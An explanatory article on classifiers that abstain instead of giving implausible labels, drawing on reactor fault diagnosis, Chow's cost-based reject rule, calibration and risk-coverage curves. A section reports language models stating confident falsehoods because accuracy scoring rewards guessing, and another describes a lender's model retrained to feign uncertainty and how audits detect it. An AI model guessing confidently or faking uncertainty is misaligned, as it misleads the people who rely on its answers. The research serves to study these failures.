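# Classifiers that abstain instead of giving implausible answers, and how visible mistakes affect user trust

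## The argument for giving no answer instead of an implausible one

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image or a set of sensor readings, to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers usually build one by labeling examples with the correct classes and letting an algorithm fit a function from inputs to labels. The finished program returns a label for every input, even when no label on the list is right. The alternative is to let it abstain, or return no label. The technical literature also calls this "rejecting", "deferring" or answering "don't know".

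The choice between abstaining and giving an implausible answer matters most in safety-critical systems, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as systems whose failure can harm their users, the public or the environment. Engineers who favour abstention in these systems have two reasons. One is safety, because a wrong label can do more harm than no label. The other is trust, because an obvious mistake makes users doubt later correct answers. People often conflate these reasons, but they rest on different facts, and one could be true without the other.

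### A fault that is not on the list

When an event pushes a nuclear plant out of steady operation (engineers call this a transient), the operators must work out from their instruments which fault they face. Attieh, Gribok and colleagues explain in *Pattern Recognition Techniques for Transient Detection to Enhance Nuclear Reactors' Operational Safety* that this is hard because there are many instruments, the fault unfolds over time, and the early readings may show nothing clear. An operator who identifies the wrong fault may take the wrong action. A diagnostic aid reads the same signals and names the fault.

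Suppose its list has two entries, a loss-of-coolant accident and a ruptured steam generator tube, and the main steam line breaks. A typical neural network computes one score s for each class and converts the scores into shares that sum to one, using a function called softmax:

share of class k = exp(s of class k) / sum of exp(s) over all classes

The program returns the class with the largest share. It has no share for "something else", so it has to label the broken steam line as one of the two accidents on the list. The winning share can still be large, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 8 and 1 give the leading class 99.9%, and so do scores of −8 and −15, even if the low values mean that neither class fits.

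The list of faults these systems can identify is normally incomplete. Attieh and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to be able to identify about thirty-six accidents and transients, but their own aid covered eight. In *Neural Networks and their Application to Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis*, a survey of thirty-four publications, Reifman (1997) points out that designers of a transient classifier have to anticipate every possible scenario, and that adding one later generally means retraining the system from scratch. Simultaneous faults make full coverage even harder, because the number of combinations soon becomes impractical to cover.

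Engineers now call the task open-set fault diagnosis. In *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025), the training labels cover one healthy state and a set of known faults. The test data also include fault types absent from training, and the program must classify the known states correctly and reject everything else.

Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, tested this on a reactor simulator with three accident types: loss of coolant, tube rupture and steam line break. They left one type out of training at a time and varied the network's internal design, which gave nine networks. All nine classified the accidents they had trained on with 100% accuracy. The researchers then added OpenMax, a method that measures how far a network's output scores are from the average scores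 of each known class and, as the distance grows, shifts weight to an extra "untrained" class. Seven of the nine networks flagged at least 99% of the cases from the missing accident type, and another flagged 89%. The worst flagged only 37.77% of the steam line breaks and misidentified the rest as accidents it had trained on, even though it had classified those known accidents perfectly.

Even these figures are probably optimistic. Kim and colleagues report the best result over a range of settings, and they concede that engineers seldom have the data on unexpected situations needed to find the best setting.

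### Distance from the training data

Thirty years earlier, Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1994) stated the problem in the second half of the title of *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ*: "some networks don't know that they don't know". They required any classifier meant to help a reactor operator to return "don't know" for a transient outside its accumulated knowledge. They argued that this takes some measure of how close the new readings are to the training set. The multilayer perceptron, the most popular neural network of the time, has no such measure. It learns boundaries between classes, so it assigns a class even to an input far beyond anything in the training data.

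Their 1994 remedy was learning vector quantization, which stores representative examples of each class and compares new inputs with them. In *Nuclear Power Plant Transient Diagnostics Using Artificial Neural Networks* (1995), Bartal, Lin and Uhrig used a probabilistic neural network instead and demonstrated it on simulator data for unit 1 of the San Onofre plant in California. They also thought the proximity measure could help explain a diagnosis by identifying similar past cases.

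Specht (1990), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks*, had set out how such a network works. It keeps one unit for every training example. Each unit responds to a new input with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the input to that example and σ is a smoothing width that the designer chooses. The response is a bell-shaped bump centred on the example. Averaging the bumps of one class, with a suitable scale factor, gives an estimate of that class's density f, meaning how thickly its examples lie around the input. Bayes' theorem then turns densities into posterior probabilities, the probabilities of the classes once the input is taken into account. For two classes A and B with base rates h (how often each occurs in the field):

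P(A given x) = h(A)·f(A) / [h(A)·f(A) + h(B)·f(B)]

A toy case with a single sensor shows the benefit. Let σ be 1 and the base rates equal, with one training example of fault A at reading 0 and one of fault B at reading 4. At a new reading of 2, midway between them, both bumps are at 14% of their peak height and each fault has a posterior of 50%. At a reading of 10, the bump for A has shrunk to exp(−50) of its peak and the bump for B to exp(−18). B's posterior is then within about one part in eighty trillion of certainty. Yet B's density there is less than a fifty-millionth of its peak, because the nearest training example is 6 units away.

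So a probabilistic network that outputs only posteriors is as overconfident as any perceptron. Its advantage is that the density remains available as a separate number. Specht remarked that the larger of the two densities can indicate how reliable the decision is. According to Attieh and colleagues, the 1995 system applied this idea by outputting "Don't Know" when a pattern had a low probability of matching any learned pattern.

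Later mathematics supports the complaint about ordinary networks, within limits. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The class scores of such a network are piecewise linear. As an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity, where every score changes linearly. If the scores have different slopes, the gaps between them grow without limit, so the leading class's softmax share approaches 100%. Refusing to answer when confidence is low therefore doesn't exclude these inputs. By contrast, in a radial basis network that feeds bumps like Specht's into softmax, the bumps shrink towards zero far from the data and the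 classes end up with nearly equal shares.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, which pixel values cannot, and it does not cover the perceptrons of the early 1990s that used smooth S-shaped units. It may not explain the results of the worst network in the Korean experiment either. That network used ReLU units, but Kim and colleagues had rescaled their signals to lie between 0 and 1, and they leave the cause of its poor results open.

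Bartal and colleagues made the case for "don't know" early and clearly, but they were probably not the first. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on abstaining classifiers to 1970. In a 1993 conference paper, *Identification of unknown categories with probabilistic neural networks*, Drake, Washburne and Specht had already used a threshold to make such a network label a pattern as unknown. Kim and Bartlett (1994), in *Error Prediction for a Nuclear Power Plant Fault-Diagnostic Advisor Using Neural Networks*, instead attached an error bound to each diagnosis. Mol, Martinez and Schirru (2003), in *A neural model for transient identification in dynamic processes*, obtained a "don't know" response from a pair of multilayer networks, which shows that a classifier can give this response without a density estimate.

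### What "extremely unlikely" can mean

An engineer who calls a label extremely unlikely may mean that its posterior probability is low, that the input is unlike the training data, or that the label contradicts what is known about the situation, and any one of these can be true without the others.

A low posterior is the narrowest of them. The posteriors of K classes sum to one, so the winning class always has at least 1/K. With the eight accident classes used by Attieh and colleagues, the returned label always has a posterior of at least 12.5%. Judged by the classifier's own posterior, a label chosen from a short list is therefore never absurd, though it may be no better than a guess.

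A classifier can give a class a posterior of almost 100% even when the input is unlike the training data, as happened with the reading of 10. In such cases the input is implausible, but you can't tell that from the posterior.

A label can also pass both of these tests and still contradict the situation. Suppose failing sensors happen to reproduce the pattern of a stopped coolant pump, which is common in the training set. The posterior and the density are both high, but the pump's own status signal, which the classifier never received, shows it running. Attieh and colleagues describe a system by Ohga and Seki (1993) that guards against this kind of error with a separate program, which compares the network's diagnosis with valve positions and pump status and treats any mismatch as a misdiagnosis.

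None of the three means that a label is wrong. Status signals sometimes fail and rare accidents do happen, so any rule that suppresses implausible labels will sometimes suppress a correct one. The three also differ in how easily a user can notice them. An operator can see that a pump is running, but nobody can see the density of training examples across the 65 signals that Attieh and colleagues judged informative. Most of the mistakes that users find obvious are therefore probably labels that contradict the situation.

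Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An ambiguous input fits two or more known classes about equally well, like the reading of 2 in the toy case. A novel input resembles nothing in the training data and may belong to no known class. The sources of novelty they list include situations missing from the training set, broken sensors, gradual drift and deliberately misleading inputs.

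Ambiguous and novel inputs need different remedies. If two classes overlap in everything the sensors measure, more training data will not separate them, but another kind of measurement might. For a novel fault, the remedy is training examples of that fault, which are missing. Bartal and colleagues used the history of a transient's classifications to make the diagnosis more accurate and consistent, a technique they called evidence accumulation. Waiting for more readings in this way can separate two known faults that look alike early on, but it cannot identify a fault the classifier has no class for. An abstention on an ambiguous input can still come with a shortlist of likely faults for the operator, whereas on a novel input even a shortlist would mislead, because the true fault would not be on it.

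### Two claims that need separate evidence

The safety claim holds only if someone acts on the labels, since a label that everyone ignores harms no one. The system must also abstain mainly where its labels would have been wrong. Finally, operators must do better with no label than with a wrong one, and this benefit must outweigh the loss of the correct labels that the system withholds and the time that people lose. Decision theory turns this comparison into a rule that weighs the losses from each outcome.

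The reactor literature makes this plausible but doesn't measure it. Reifman warns that incorrect inferences during an emergency could confuse and mislead operators, with potentially catastrophic consequences, but he cites no accident in which that happened. For similar reasons, Kim and colleagues argue for leaving the decision to the operator in situations a model cannot handle. Their experiment tested whether software detects an unfamiliar accident, but it did not include operators, so it doesn't show how well they would cope if the software named the wrong accident or gave no name.

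The trust claim is that an implausible answer leads users to discount later answers that are correct. For this to happen, they must notice the mistake and treat it as evidence about the whole system rather than as a one-off. An abstention must also reduce trust less than the mistake would have. If people take repeated "don't know" answers as a sign of a useless system, the argument fails even if its premise about mistakes is sound. Hendrickx and colleagues mention greater user trust as a benefit of abstaining, but only in one sentence and with no study behind it. Only experiments on how people react to obvious mistakes can settle the matter. Some loss of trust would also be healthy, because users should doubt a classifier that is often wrong.

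Trust here means a user's belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user follows the system's answer. An operator may distrust a diagnostic aid but follow it because there is no time to check, or trust it but check every label because the procedures require it. A drop in questionnaire scores therefore does not show that anyone has stopped using correct answers.

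The safety claim depends on whether operators rely on the classifier's labels. A label so absurd that every operator dismisses it may reduce trust, but it will seldom cause the wrong action. A wrong label that looks right can cause the wrong action, and it does not reduce trust until somebody discovers the error. Suppressing only the absurd labels may therefore protect the system's reputation but do little for plant safety.

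## When abstaining costs less than answering

The safety claim depends on comparing losses, and the mathematics for doing so comes from work on machines that read print. Poor printing and noise in the device garbled the characters, so a machine sometimes had to output either a doubtful letter or nothing. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in decision theory. He assigned a loss to errors, rejected characters and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Hendrickx and colleagues trace the field to a 1970 work, but Chow's paper appeared thirteen years earlier.

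### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs E, an abstention costs A and a correct label costs nothing. If the classifier's label has posterior probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so giving it has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. Abstaining costs A whatever the true class turns out to be. Giving the label is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)E < A

Dividing by E and rearranging gives the cut-off:

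p > 1 − A/E

Every error costs the same here, so the label with the highest posterior probability has the lowest expected cost, and the system only needs to compare that label with abstaining. Costs add across inputs, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost for each input also minimizes the total expected cost.

If an error costs E = 100 and an abstention costs A = 5, the cut-off is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. A label with a posterior of 0.97 has an expected cost of 3, so the system gives it. At 0.93 the expected cost is 7, so the system abstains. Over a hundred inputs at 0.93, answering would produce about seven errors and cost about 700, whereas abstaining costs 500. Abstaining saves about 200 but withholds about ninety-three correct labels, so an operator who later checks the withheld labels will find that nearly all of them were right.

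The cut-off depends only on the ratio of A to E, so an engineer can set it knowing only that an error is, say, twenty times as bad as an abstention. Highleyman (1962) stated that a sensible rule requires an error to be worse than a rejection, and a rejection worse than a correct answer. If abstaining carried no penalty, the system would answer only when it was certain, and if the penalty equalled that for an error, it would never abstain. With fewer classes, it stops abstaining at a smaller A relative to E, because the highest posterior among K classes cannot fall below 1/K. With two classes, the system always answers once A exceeds half of E. With the eight accident classes of the reactor aid described earlier, the limit is 87.5% of E.

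### Errors with unequal costs

The simple cut-off treats every error alike. A vehicle's camera system that takes a car for a truck has usually made a harmless mistake, while one that takes a pedestrian for a car may kill someone. To allow for this, let C(k, j) be the cost of giving label j when the true class is k. The expected cost of label j for an input x is then

cost of j = sum over all classes k of P(k given x) × C(k, j)

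The system computes the expected cost of answering with each label and abstains if even the lowest exceeds A, the cost of abstaining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek set out this general form in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) and note that Chow's 1970 paper covered only errors of equal cost. But Chow had already assigned different weights to different types of error in 1957, and Highleyman credits him with the general solution.

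Suppose the classifier gives an object posteriors of 0.48 for car, 0.40 for truck and 0.12 for pedestrian. Confusing a car with a truck costs 1, labelling a pedestrian as either vehicle costs 50, and abstaining costs 5. Labelling a car or truck as a pedestrian makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily. The table gives the expected costs when this last error costs 10 and when it costs 4.

| Output | False "pedestrian" costs 10 | False "pedestrian" costs 4 |
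|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.40 × 1 + 0.12 × 50 = 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Truck | 0.48 × 1 + 0.12 × 50 = 6.48 | 6.48 |
| Pedestrian | 0.88 × 10 = 8.80 | 0.88 × 4 = 3.52 |
| Abstain | 5.00 | 5.00 |

If a false alarm costs 10, every label has an expected cost above 5, the cost of abstaining, so the system abstains. If a false alarm costs 4, the best output is "pedestrian", even though that is the least likely of the three classes. The system switches from "pedestrian" to abstaining when the false-alarm cost rises above 5/0.88, or about 5.7. The doubt between car and truck matters little, because 6.00 of the 6.40 expected cost of answering "car" comes from the 12% chance of a pedestrian.

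No single cut-off on the top posterior can reproduce decisions like these. With the false-alarm cost still at 10, an object might have posteriors of 0.50 for car, 0.48 for truck and 0.02 for pedestrian. The label "car" then has an expected cost of 0.48 + 1.00 = 1.48, so the system gives that label even though it is as likely to be wrong as right. If the posteriors are instead 0.89 for car and 0.11 for pedestrian, "car" has an expected cost of 5.50, and the system abstains even though the label has an 89% chance of being right.

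The safety claim therefore holds only for some cost structures. Abstaining is the safer choice when every available label, including the most cautious one, has a higher expected cost. That condition fails if a false alarm costs less than an abstention. If a false alarm costs 4 and an abstention costs 5, the expected cost of a warning never exceeds 4, so the system should never abstain and only has to decide when to warn. Suppose the object must be either a car or a pedestrian, q is the posterior probability that it is a pedestrian, and missing a pedestrian costs 50. Warning then has a lower expected cost than not warning when 4(1 − q) < 50q, which means when q exceeds 7.4%. If missing a pedestrian cost 5,000, the threshold would fall to 0.08%.

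An extremely unlikely label is usually a poor description of the object, but it may still be a warning worth giving, and a filter on low posteriors would remove it. Giving such warnings also produces many false alarms. Just above 7.4%, more than nine warnings in ten are false. If drivers or operators start to ignore warnings as a result, then the figure of 4 for a false alarm was too low, because it left out the effect on later warnings.

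### Targets instead of costs

Engineers often cannot put a number on A, the abstention cost. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and abstentions may be measured in different units. In a reactor, for instance, a wrong diagnosis may damage the plant, while an abstention takes up an operator's time. Engineers can instead set a target for either coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, or selective risk, the error rate among those inputs (or the average cost of those errors, if costs differ). They can require a certain coverage and minimise selective risk, or permit a certain selective risk and maximise coverage. Franc and colleagues credit both formulations to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek, although Chow had already considered minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate.

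The three approaches can lead to the same choice of which inputs to answer. Suppose a classifier receives ten kinds of input equally often, and its labels for them have error probabilities of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 12%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If the engineer requires 60% coverage, the best choice is to answer the first six, which gives a selective risk of 3%. The same six are best if the engineer instead caps selective risk at 3%. Chow's rule also selects them if an abstention is a tenth as bad as an error, because it then accepts every label with less than a 10% chance of being wrong.

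Franc and colleagues proved that this agreement is general. Each of the engineer's three problems has an optimal system that picks the label with the lowest expected cost, answers if that cost is below a threshold and abstains if it is above. The systems differ only in the threshold and in how they treat inputs that fall exactly on it, where they may have to choose at random whether to answer. For example, if the permitted risk is 5%, answering seven of the ten kinds gives a risk of 4.3% and answering eight gives 6.25%. The optimal system answers the eighth kind one time in three, which brings the risk to exactly 5%. With continuous measurements, inputs rarely fall exactly on the threshold, so the system has no need to randomise.

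The proof means that engineers can build the classifier as if it had to answer everything, then add the abstention rule and tune its threshold on data. To decide when to abstain, they don't need exact expected costs, only a score that ranks the inputs in the same order.

Because the solution is shared, every target also implies an abstention cost. Franc and Prusa, in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, derived an explicit relation between this cost and the permitted risk. In the ten-input example, an engineer who demands 60% coverage implicitly sets the cost of an abstention at between 8% and 12% of the cost of an error.

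A risk target limits the average error across answers. With a permitted risk of 5%, the system answers the seventh kind of input even though that label has a 12% chance of being wrong, because the easy inputs bring the average down. This matters for safety, since an operator who reads "5% error" as a promise about each answer will underestimate the risk in hard cases.

Targets also don't remove the need to compare one error with another. *MOBA* (2019) notes that the required-coverage model still needs to know how severe each kind of misclassification is, or at least their relative severity. If an engineer counts all errors equally, an object scored 0.89 for car and 0.11 for pedestrian ranks as much safer than one split almost evenly between car and truck, so the system would answer the more dangerous case first.

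### Scores that reward guessing

Developers often train and test their systems on accuracy, the share of all inputs that a system answers correctly. Accuracy gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention. In Chow's terms, A equals E, so the cut-off 1 − A/E is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about language models, which compose an answer instead of picking one from a list but can also abstain. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, wanted to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that these models state confidently. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They compare this to students who guess on an exam because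 a blank scores no better than a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that always signals uncertainty and a Model B that is similar but guesses instead. Suppose both can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and a quarter of B's guesses on the other 40 are right. With one point for each right answer, B scores 70 and A scores 60, although B makes 30 errors and A makes none. They also examined ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

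*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, adds a comparison of two real models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

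Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, then an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p > L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 3 gives a cut-off of 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. This is Chow's rule in another notation. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses A = 1 and an error loses E = 1 + L, so A/E = 1/(1 + L).

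Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then frontier models. They also tested a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no stated penalty, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would drop it. With the scoring rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstained would have outscored them.

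These results establish that a model that guesses ranks above one that abstains when models are scored by accuracy, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from this scoring. Linking the two relies on the claim that developers select models by their benchmark scores. That claim is plausible, but the researchers did not train the same model under two scoring schemes to measure the effect.

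*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) changed the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The standard reward for short questions is one for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including an admission of uncertainty. The new reward also gave one for expressing uncertainty. After this training, the language model Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It abstained mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong, and its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

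Under Chow's rule, the new reward for abstaining is too high. Abstaining carries no penalty, so the cut-off is 1 and the best policy is to answer only when certain. Yet the model still answered almost half of the questions, so the best policy under a reward is a poor predictor of how far training will move a model. A smaller reward for abstaining is easier to justify, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards can cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

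Stating the penalty in the question, without any training, does much less for small models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, though not enough. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found models that kept answering when the penalty for an error far outweighed the possible gain.

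### Where the rule breaks down

Chow's rule needs a cost for each outcome, and engineers usually have to estimate these. Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. With E at 100, raising A from 2 to 10 lowers the cut-off from 0.98 to 0.90, which matters little if few inputs fall in that range. In the pedestrian example, however, raising the false-alarm cost from 5 to 6 turns a warning into an abstention. Costs also change with the situation, since braking unnecessarily is worse with a truck close behind. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about language models, noting that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. An engineer who is unsure of the costs can rerun the decisions over the plausible range and see which ones change.

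The posteriors can also be wrong. Suppose a classifier reports 97% for a group of labels of which only 90% are correct. With E = 100 and A = 5, the system gives these labels because their expected cost appears to be 3 each, less than the cost of abstaining. Their true expected cost is 10, twice the cost of abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the posteriors contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Scoring rules for language models have the same weakness. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a penalty creates an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

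Calibrating probabilities on one dataset may not help on another. Moon also applied the cut-off outside the models, using the models' own estimates of whether their answers were correct. At a threshold of 0.75, after calibration on one set of trivia questions, this method scored worse on a different set than simply instructing the models to answer or abstain.

Novel inputs are the extreme case. In the earlier toy example, the reading of 10 gave fault B a posterior of almost exactly 1, so Chow's rule would accept that label at practically any cut-off. Changing the costs doesn't help, because the expected cost is summed over the known classes and omits the possibility that the input belongs to none of them. For this reason, *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) extends the abstention models to inputs from outside the training distribution.

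Finally, the rule assumes that abstaining has a tolerable outcome. The cost of 5 in the pedestrian example makes sense if the vehicle slows down when it has no label. If it carries on at full speed, abstaining in front of a pedestrian is about as bad as calling the pedestrian a car. The cost of abstaining then depends on the true class, and the system has to average it over the classes, as it does for a label. If an abstention costs 2 when the object is a vehicle and 40 when it is a pedestrian, its expected cost is 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 40 = 6.56. With a false alarm at 10, the output with the lowest expected cost is now "car" at 6.40, although the chance of a pedestrian is still 12%. Moving the cut-off cannot make that output safe. The engineers would have to give the vehicle a better response to a missing label or reduce the cost of a false alarm.

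## Measuring a classifier's doubt and choosing the cut-off

Chow's rule compares the probability that a label is right with a cut-off. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so engineers compute a substitute called a confidence score. How well a system abstains depends mainly on this score. If wrong labels tend to score lower than correct ones, a cut-off removes many errors and few correct answers. If both score alike, moving the cut-off changes only how often the system answers.

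### From raw scores to a confidence score

Suppose a vehicle's camera system can label an object as a car, a truck or a pedestrian. For one object, its network produces raw scores of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into shares. Its general form includes a number T, the temperature, which is normally 1:

share of class k = exp(s of class k / T) / sum of exp(s / T) over all classes

With T at 1, the shares are 86.7% for car, 11.7% for truck and 1.6% for pedestrian. The system therefore labels the object "car" with 86.7% confidence. If an abstention is 15% as bad as an error, the cut-off is 85%, so the system answers.

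Engineers use the largest share because of how networks learn. They usually train networks to minimise log loss, the average of −log(share of the correct class) over the training examples. For any input, the expected loss is lowest when the shares equal the true posterior probabilities. A flexible enough network with unlimited data would therefore output these probabilities, and its largest share would be the probability that the label is right. Real networks only approximate this, but the largest share works well in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) cites a large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues (2023) that found the largest share hard to beat.

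The argument applies only to inputs like those in the training data. Log loss has no term for an object that never appears in training, so training does nothing to make the shares for such an object sensible. Hein and colleagues proved that the leading share of a ReLU network usually approaches 100% as inputs move far from the training data. If an unfamiliar object doubled the scores in the example to 8, 4 and 0, the confidence in "car" would rise to 98.2%, even if the object looked no more like a car.

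### Calibration by temperature scaling

Even on familiar inputs, the largest share may overstate how often the classifier is right. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that labels given with 87% confidence are right 87% of the time. To check this, engineers sort labels into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the percentage of labels that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of labels in each bin. For example, if 200 of 1,000 labels have an average confidence of 90% but only 160 of them are right, that bin has a gap of ten percentage points. If the other bins have no gap, the expected calibration error is 0.02, or two percentage points.

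Temperature scaling is the most common correction. The engineer leaves the network unchanged and chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples held out from training. A T above 1 makes the shares more even without changing which class has the largest share. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) gives typical values from networks that sort small photographs into ten classes with about 95% accuracy. Fitting on 5,000 held-out images gave temperatures between 1.33 and 1.39. Minimising the calibration error instead of log loss gave about 1.25, so the result depends slightly on the criterion.

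With T at 1.35, the shares for the object in the example become 78.2%, 17.8% and 4.0%. The confidence in "car" is now below 85%, so the system abstains.

The correction matters here because the cut-off is calculated from costs and assumes that the confidence is a true probability. An engineer who only wants to answer the most confident 70% of inputs just needs to rank them by confidence. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change that ranking, because the confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores. With three or more classes, it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one input has scores of −2, −3 and −3 and another has scores of 0, −0.1 and −3. The first input has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1 (57.6% against 51.2%), but the second has the higher confidence at a temperature of 3 (42.8% against 41.1%). They argue that such swaps are rare because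 they need closely matched scores.

Temperature scaling also does little for novel inputs. The held-out examples come from the known classes, so they don't show how far to lower the confidence on other inputs. And if the gaps between scores grow without limit, the confidence still approaches 100% after the gaps are divided by 1.35, only more slowly.

Calibration can also be used to detect dishonest abstention. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender can retrain its model so that confidence drops for those applicants while the predicted labels stay the same, then send the applicants into a long review as "uncertain" cases. An auditor with a reference dataset can detect this, because the predicted labels for that group are right far more often than the stated confidence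 implies. The auditor also needs proof that the reported scores come from the deployed model, and the thesis proposes a cryptographic method for providing it.

### Disagreement and distance

Engineers can get more information from a deep ensemble, in which they train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average the networks' shares. The networks tend to produce similar shares where training examples are plentiful, but their shares may differ where examples are scarce, because the data constrain them less.

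Suppose five networks each score an object at 60% for "car", with the rest of the score going to the same second class. The image is then probably ambiguous. For another object, three networks score "car" at 98% and two at 3%. The average is again 60%, so with a cut-off of 85% the system abstains in both cases. But the disagreement in the second case suggests that the training data did not determine how to label such an object, which may mean that it is novel.

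An ensemble can still miss novel inputs. All five networks learned from the same examples, often with the same design, so they may extrapolate in the same way. If each gives an unfamiliar object a 99% share for "car", they agree and their average is also 99%.

Measuring an input's distance from the training examples addresses novelty more directly. Specht's densities and the "don't know" output of Bartal and colleagues use the same principle. An engineer might compute the distance from each new input to its tenth-nearest training example and set a limit that 99% of ordinary held-out inputs fall within. The system abstains beyond that limit, so it also rejects about 1% of ordinary inputs.

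Choosing what to measure is difficult. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes many pixel values but not what the photograph shows, so the distance between raw images is a poor measure of how similar their contents are. Engineers therefore often compare features, the internal numbers from which the network computes its scores. Training shapes these features to separate the known classes and may discard the details that would distinguish a novel object, so a tram could end up with almost the same features as a truck. A similar loss of detail might explain why OpenMax missed most of the steam line breaks in one of the reactor networks.

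Distance also misses many ambiguous inputs. If the training set contains plenty of blurred cars and blurred trucks that look alike, a new blurred vehicle lies close to both groups.

| Measure | Ambiguous input | Novel input |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | Usually low, so the system abstains | Often high, so the system answers |
| Largest share after temperature scaling | Usually low, and closer to the true probability | Often still high |
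| Ensemble | Low average, often with little disagreement | Disagreement, if the networks extrapolate differently |
| Distance from training examples | Often small, so the system answers | Large, if the features preserve the difference |

A system that handles both kinds of input therefore needs two checks. Suppose the object with scores of 4, 2 and 0 lies within the distance limit. It passes the novelty check, but its confidence of 78.2% is too low to pass the confidence check. The system abstains and can offer "car or truck" as a shortlist. If the object were beyond the limit, the system should abstain whatever the confidence and offer no shortlist.

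### Selective risk against coverage

To see what a confidence score achieves, engineers sort labelled test cases by confidence and count the errors that remain at each cut-off. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong:

| Cases answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 80 | 8.0% |
| Most confident 900 | 90% | 40 | 4.4% |
| Most confident 700 | 70% | 10 | 1.4% |

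The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible cut-off. A score unrelated to correctness would give a flat line at about 8%, because abstaining would remove the same fraction of correct labels as of wrong ones.

The differences between rows matter more for choosing a cut-off than the rows themselves. The 100 least confident cases contain 40 errors, so abstaining on them withholds 60 correct labels. The next 200 contain 30 errors and 170 correct labels. Under Chow's rule, abstaining on the first group is worthwhile if an abstention is less than 40% as bad as an error. For the second group, the limit is 15%.

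An ideal score would rank all 920 correct labels above all 80 wrong ones, so the selective risk would be zero up to 92% coverage. At 95% coverage, the system would make 30 errors in 950 answers, or 3.2%. The area between the real curve and this ideal one measures how far the real score falls short across all cut-offs. In the example, the ten errors among the 700 most confident answers contribute to this area. Abstention handles these errors worst, because raising the cut-off enough to remove them would also discard hundreds more correct labels.

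### Why real classifiers fall short of the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to five sources. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier gets some of them wrong. The network may be too simple to learn the best rule. The confidence score may rank wrong labels above correct ones. The test set is finite, which adds chance variation to the measured curve. Finally, training may stop before the network reaches its best fit, or the inputs in use may differ from the training data. The researchers derive an upper bound on the shortfall by adding a term for each source. They concede that the terms interact, since a larger network often ranks its labels better too. The bound therefore does not show exactly how much of the shortfall comes from each source.

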